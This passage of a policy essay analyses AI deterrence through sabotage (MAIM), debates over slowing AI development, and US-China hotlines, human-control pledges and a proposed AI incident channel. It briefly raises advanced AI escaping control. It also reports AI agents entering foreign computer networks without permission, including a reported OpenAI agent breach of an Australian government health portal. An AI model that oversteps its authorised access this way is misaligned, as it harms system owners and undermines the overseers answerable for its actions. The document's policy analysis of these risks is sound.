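| Red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to act |
| Warning | Sensors detect missiles in flight | A state may hide a project or how capable it is |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Surviving forces | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows whether a victim could still respond |
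| Effect | A retaliatory strike almost certainly succeeds | The owner may rebuild data centers or move the work |
| Control | Weapons do not launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments think in these terms yet |

The comparison makes nuclear deterrence look more reliable than it was, since officers in 1979 and 1983 had to decide within minutes whether the missiles on their screens were real. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also object that some of these conditions do not apply to MAIM. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, so they do not need forces that survive a first strike. Sabotage can also deter even if no one knows who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM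 to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

The weakest of the three premises is that a state can see its rival's project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons. Progress can depend on algorithms that satellites cannot detect, a breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it, and the work may be spread across many laboratories. Spying is provocative, because an agent who can watch a project can also steal from it. Officials might also misread what they see. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, American officials might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence.

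Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has begun an intelligence recursion, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real one 80 percent of the time but mistake ordinary work for one 20 percent of the time. An alarm would then have only about a 17 percent chance of being correct, so a government that attacked on every alarm would hit ordinary projects about five times out of six.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any AI race dangerous, with or without their plan. They also say that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence under most projections, which would leave time to recheck an alarm, and that inspections would make alarms more reliable. But a government that has announced it will attack dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on a doubtful alarm than one that has not. The start of a recursion may also be hard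 to date. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies. No single event will mark the day when people stop contributing.

There is a stronger case that sabotage is possible. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment in very large buildings, laboratories have poor security, and a few suppliers make the best chips. A rival could put data centers underground or spread the work across sites, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that doing so would slow the rival down and reveal its hostile intentions.

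Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND found a deeper problem with the threat of sabotage, which is that a country loses its AI program if it gives in and would lose little else if its rivals carried out the threat. Suppose winning is worth 100 points and having no program is worth nothing. If sabotage works 90 percent of the time and destroys only the program, racing is still worth 10 points on average, so the threat does not deter. To deter, successful sabotage would have to inflict additional losses of more than 11 points, or more than 100 if it worked only half the time. Even an uncertain nuclear threat is enough to deter, because the country would also lose its cities.

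Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat of attack would be useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to spend money protecting its data centers, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would face heavier attacks as it continued.

Rivals must also believe the threat. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese threat against American data centers could look like a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney write that most people regard training AI as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, as they did toward mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that a vague red line can deter. They cite the United States, which has never said how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear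 response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. The example is only partly reassuring, since Volt Typhoon got into American utilities anyway, and a government saving that access for a war would have no reason to use it earlier.

Like the ABM Treaty, MAIM treats protection as a threat. A well-defended data center would alarm rivals just as a city with missile defenses did. But in 1972 both sides kept submarines that could survive an attack, so neither had to rush to strike first. Data centers have no such protection under MAIM, so a government that suspects a rival is about to attack its data centers has reason to attack first. AI Frontiers calls this spiral deeply unstable. In terms of the earlier formula, being struck under MAIM is much worse than striking first.

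Several RAND researchers would reduce that gap by making countries harder to hurt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reaches AGI first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurances. Another RAND study suggests that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it handled the resulting disruptions better. Leaders who believed this would be less afraid of losing the sprint and less tempted to start a preventive war. None of this would help much if superintelligence really did give the winner total control within weeks.

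### The argument over pace

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics called the signatories naive about China and accused them of seeking rules that would protect their own companies. Some asked why the signatories did not stop work themselves.

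Amodei called for a slowdown in September and again in November. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the September call, but Trump played it down. *The New York Times* reported that Trump thought a smart president was all it took to rein in AI. Rendall and colleagues oppose that approach because at most one country can win, that country may not be the United States, and the administration has shown little concern for whether anyone would control superintelligence.

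A slowdown is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view of China. In January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In May, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Speed and caution are compatible only while democracies have a lead. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in April 2025 that China was about six months behind. If that were still true, and American companies had to wait 90 days before each much stronger model could help build the next, two such waits would erase the lead unless China also slowed down.

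Anthropic accepts that acting alone achieves little. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the pause the company proposed in June 2026 would start only if leading laboratories in several countries, including China, stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. The commentary also discusses the proposal as part of the company's long-term positioning, which suggests that some Chinese readers see a commercial motive in it.

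The United States has previously failed to win agreement on restraining a technology in which it led. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international organization. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose work Hatz reviews, concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They think the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They also think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make it stable.

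## Hotlines and promises of human control

Rivals that will not limit a technology can still agree on what to do when something goes wrong with it. Diplomats call these arrangements confidence-building measures. They are usually voluntary steps, such as hotlines or notifications, that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several in the decade before the ABM Treaty, and the record of those measures is the best guide to what similar steps might do for AI.

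### What the superpowers tried

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's letter of October 26, 1962. Two days later he announced on Moscow radio that he would withdraw his missiles, because a diplomatic message would have been too slow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line and keep it open at all hours. They chose teleprinters over telephones, so each leader had a written text and some time to think about it.

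Leaders first used the hotline in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, and aircraft from American carriers flew toward it. Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to help the ship. Soviet vessels were shadowing the American fleet, so Soviet leaders could compare the message with what the aircraft did. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria, and Johnson sent the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. In December 1979, just after Soviet troops killed Afghanistan's leader, Brezhnev used it to assure Carter that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter said publicly that this was untrue.

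In a September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorized launches and to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their warning screens if these could create a risk of nuclear war, and to announce missile tests that would fly beyond their own territory toward the other country. The clause on warning screens closely fits Petrov's alarm of 1983, but the Soviet Union kept that alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. A government has strong reasons not to tell a rival that its satellites can mistake sunlight for missiles.

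The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 has the best record. By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of the other navy's ships and could not aim guns or missile launchers at them, stage mock attacks or shine searchlights at their bridges. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. John Lehman, a hawkish American navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

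The naval rules covered the high seas and depended on both navies wanting to avoid trouble. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had sailed into waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage that Moscow rejected. Each government had ordered its ships to assert its position, so clearer signals would not have prevented the collisions.

### A lower fear with the same weapons

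In the earlier formula, a hotline can lower *p*, a leader's estimate of the chance of attack, but it cannot raise the threshold *a*/*b*. Suppose the threshold is 30 percent and a leader who sees unusual troop movements puts the chance of attack at 40 percent. If a believable message lowers that estimate to 25 percent, the leader has reason to wait. But if a new weapon later cuts the threshold to 20 percent, the leader has reason to strike despite the message. Confidence-building measures also offer little protection from a greedy state, which can use a hotline to lie or gain time.

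Erica Lonergan, whose study of cyber incidents found little escalation, sees the same limits in communication channels for AI. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) writes that the channels Washington and Beijing are now discussing would neither restrain either country's innovation nor change the balance of AI power. They also have no means of enforcement or verification, so she would judge them by whether they reduce opacity and the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. That is the right standard, although a channel could meet it even as the AI race accelerated.

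### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar pledge two years earlier. Such a pledge would be harder to get from Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, or from North Korea, whose law provides for "automatic" retaliation. The Straits Times reported that Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the Biden-Xi statement an important point of convergence, even though both countries showed signs of putting more AI into nuclear and related systems.

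The 2024 wording is narrower than the 2022 American pledge because it covers only the decision, not the actions that inform it. A government could hand its early warning entirely to software and still keep the 2024 promise, as long as a person gave the final order.

In September 2026, before Xi's visit to Washington, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to the White House, Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI), with the next exchange due by November. In the Chinese account, as Lonergan quotes it, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI," and AI must stay under human control.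 The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they both favored minimum guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that officials had held a separate session of the dialogue or opened the channel. The leaders' conversation may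 have been the only exchange before the deadline.

The meeting between Trump and Xi produced a new promise, at least by the American account. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general statement that did not mention military operations. It said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control," according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent saw no conflict, because he thought the pledge had nothing to do with competition. He is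 right that the two can coexist, but this also means that the pledge does not restrain the competition.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the text had been softened, so countries will "elaborate" on an accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting them.

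The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so one government can block a deal. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might focus on its shortcomings.

A binding treaty would go further than a hotline because it would limit what armies can do. The states with the most advanced programs have the most to lose from such a limit and can veto it. They also have reason to refuse because their rivals' programs are secret. Britain and Japan accepted limits on battleships between the wars partly because shipyards are hard to hide.

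### What counts as human control

Bessent described the Shenzhen pledge in two ways. In one version, humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and in the other, no major military operation should be *launched* without human involvement. An officer who releases a thousand drones that then choose their own targets would satisfy the second version but probably not the first. The second version might not cover the automated network defenses that worry Tianjiao Jiang, because blocking an intruder would hardly count as a major operation.

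The wording of the 2024 statement on human control would have allowed Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, if Schwartz and Horowitz are right that an officer in the bunker made the final decision.

People can also keep the final decision but lose control of the steps that lead to it. The head of U.S. Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission. In a speech that July, Daryl Kimball warned that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of war plans and key decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A president who chooses from options that software has drafted and ranked has only limited control. Kimball wrote in September that the nuclear-armed states had not held sustained discussions of how each would apply the principle of keeping a human in the loop.

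In the Brookings paper with Melanie Sisson, Jiang proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the United States and China cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. This would help, but it may be the hardest part of his plan to negotiate, because each side would have to reveal something about how its systems work. The Incidents at Sea Agreement suggests an easier way to begin. It set no minimum distance between ships but required captains to keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and officers worked out what that meant by arguing over real cases every year. American and Chinese officers could do the same with hypothetical cases. They could discuss whether ten seconds is enough time for an officer to approve a target, or whether a person controls a system whose advice they have never refused.

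### Promises that nobody can inspect

Satellites cannot show whether a launch order needs human approval. Almost any state, greedy or not, can easily promise human control over nuclear weapons, so by Glaser's test the promise reveals little about its motives. Governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches on its own, according to Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, but they have not formally committed to renouncing one.

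The older agreements varied in how easily each side could check on the other, and so do the newer ones.

| Measure | What each side undertakes | Could the other side notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Keep a direct line open | Yes, operators test it constantly |
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | Report dangerous accidents and unexplained warnings | Seldom, as the alarm of 1983 showed |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Keep clear and stage no mock attacks | Yes, the crews see it happen |
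| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Keep human control over nuclear use | No |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Alert the other to serious AI incidents | Only if the victim finds the incident itself |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Bessent's account) | Involve a human in major military actions | Hardly ever |

The naval agreement worked partly because it regulated conduct rather than the ships themselves. Some rules for AI could do the same. Sisson's rule would allow only people to start cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, and Jiang would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. A government that found hostile code in its launch network would know that somebody had broken in, but not whether a person had ordered it, so it could not tell whether Sisson's rule had been broken. A ban on all intrusions into nuclear command systems, by people or AI, would make violations easier to judge. It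 would also be harder to agree on, because both countries presumably want to spy on those systems.

Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks," which would stop a command system from taking AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks would face the same problem of proof, although a government that wanted them for its own safety would have little reason to cheat. Perry World House is more hopeful about verifying software in general. Because AI began as a commercial technology, many of the standards and methods for testing it are already partly public, so negotiators can refer to them without exposing a secret program. A country could promise to put its military systems through a published test, which its rival could study, though it would not see the results.

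The incident channel might provide better evidence than any promise if governments used it early. Suppose Chinese officials think it equally likely that Washington ordered an intrusion and that an American AI agent acted alone. Suppose also that if the agent had acted alone, Washington would warn them before they found the intruder nine times in ten. If Washington had ordered the intrusion, it would warn them only one time in 50, because a warning would expose the operation. A warning would then lower the chance that Washington ordered the intrusion from 50 percent to about 2 percent.

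If no warning comes, the chance rises to about 91 percent, so once both sides rely on a channel, silence looks like guilt. That is dangerous if the American government says nothing only because it does not know about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling each other. He expects one likely trigger to be an AI agent that gets into computers in either country without permission. Australia has already reported a breach of this kind, saying that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal.

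### Calls that nobody answered

The record of US-China hotlines is poor. In May 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's calls for about a week, although the two countries had set up a line between their leaders the year before. American officials again had trouble reaching anyone in authority after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in April 2001. In August 2022 China canceled several military talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused the Pentagon's call.

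Some of this silence is deliberate. Beijing has withdrawn military contact when angry, and Chinese officials have compared crisis rules to seat belts that encourage a speeding driver. On this view, American ships and aircraft would come closer to China's coast if Washington felt sure it could talk its way out of an accident. The argument has some logic, since fear of an accident does restrain people, but it assumes that every accident comes from a risk somebody took on purpose. An AI agent could break into a hospital's computers without anyone having chosen to risk a crisis.

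Crisis communication with Beijing is slow partly because of how decisions are made there. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer." Jiang's proposal for a military hotline on AI incidents could avoid some of this delay. It would let either government tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. If the leaders approved those messages in advance, an officer on duty could send "under investigation" within minutes, without first asking what China's position was. The message would prove little, but it would give the other side a reason to wait for better evidence.

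Chinese officials who wanted to report an incident to Washington might not know whom to call, because the American government divides responsibility for AI among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles. Neither government has publicly endorsed the Sisson-Jiang proposals.

Ordinary military contacts between the United States and China have improved. In early November, defense officials from the two countries met in Washington and discussed additional channels for managing a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Two weeks later, naval officers in Shanghai reviewed how each side had followed the existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military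 maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). American and Soviet officers held similar reviews every year under the 1972 agreement. Senior commanders have also resumed talks after a two-year freeze, but a memorandum on preventing accidents remains unfinished, partly because of disagreements within the U.S. administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

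These contacts have resumed while relations are good, so they do not show that anyone will answer the phone in a crisis. Unlike the older lines, an AI channel could be used regularly in peacetime. If agents keep straying into foreign networks, technical staff on both sides would have small incidents to report often and would learn whose reports to believe. Lonergan's own research suggests that most of those incidents would not have escalated anyway. The calls would matter most if an agent got into a nuclear command system during a standoff over Taiwan, when Chinese leaders would be most inclined to stay silent. Sisson thinks such an incident should reach the leaders of both countries quickly, but when an American president tried to reach his Chinese counterpart directly in 1999, it took a week.
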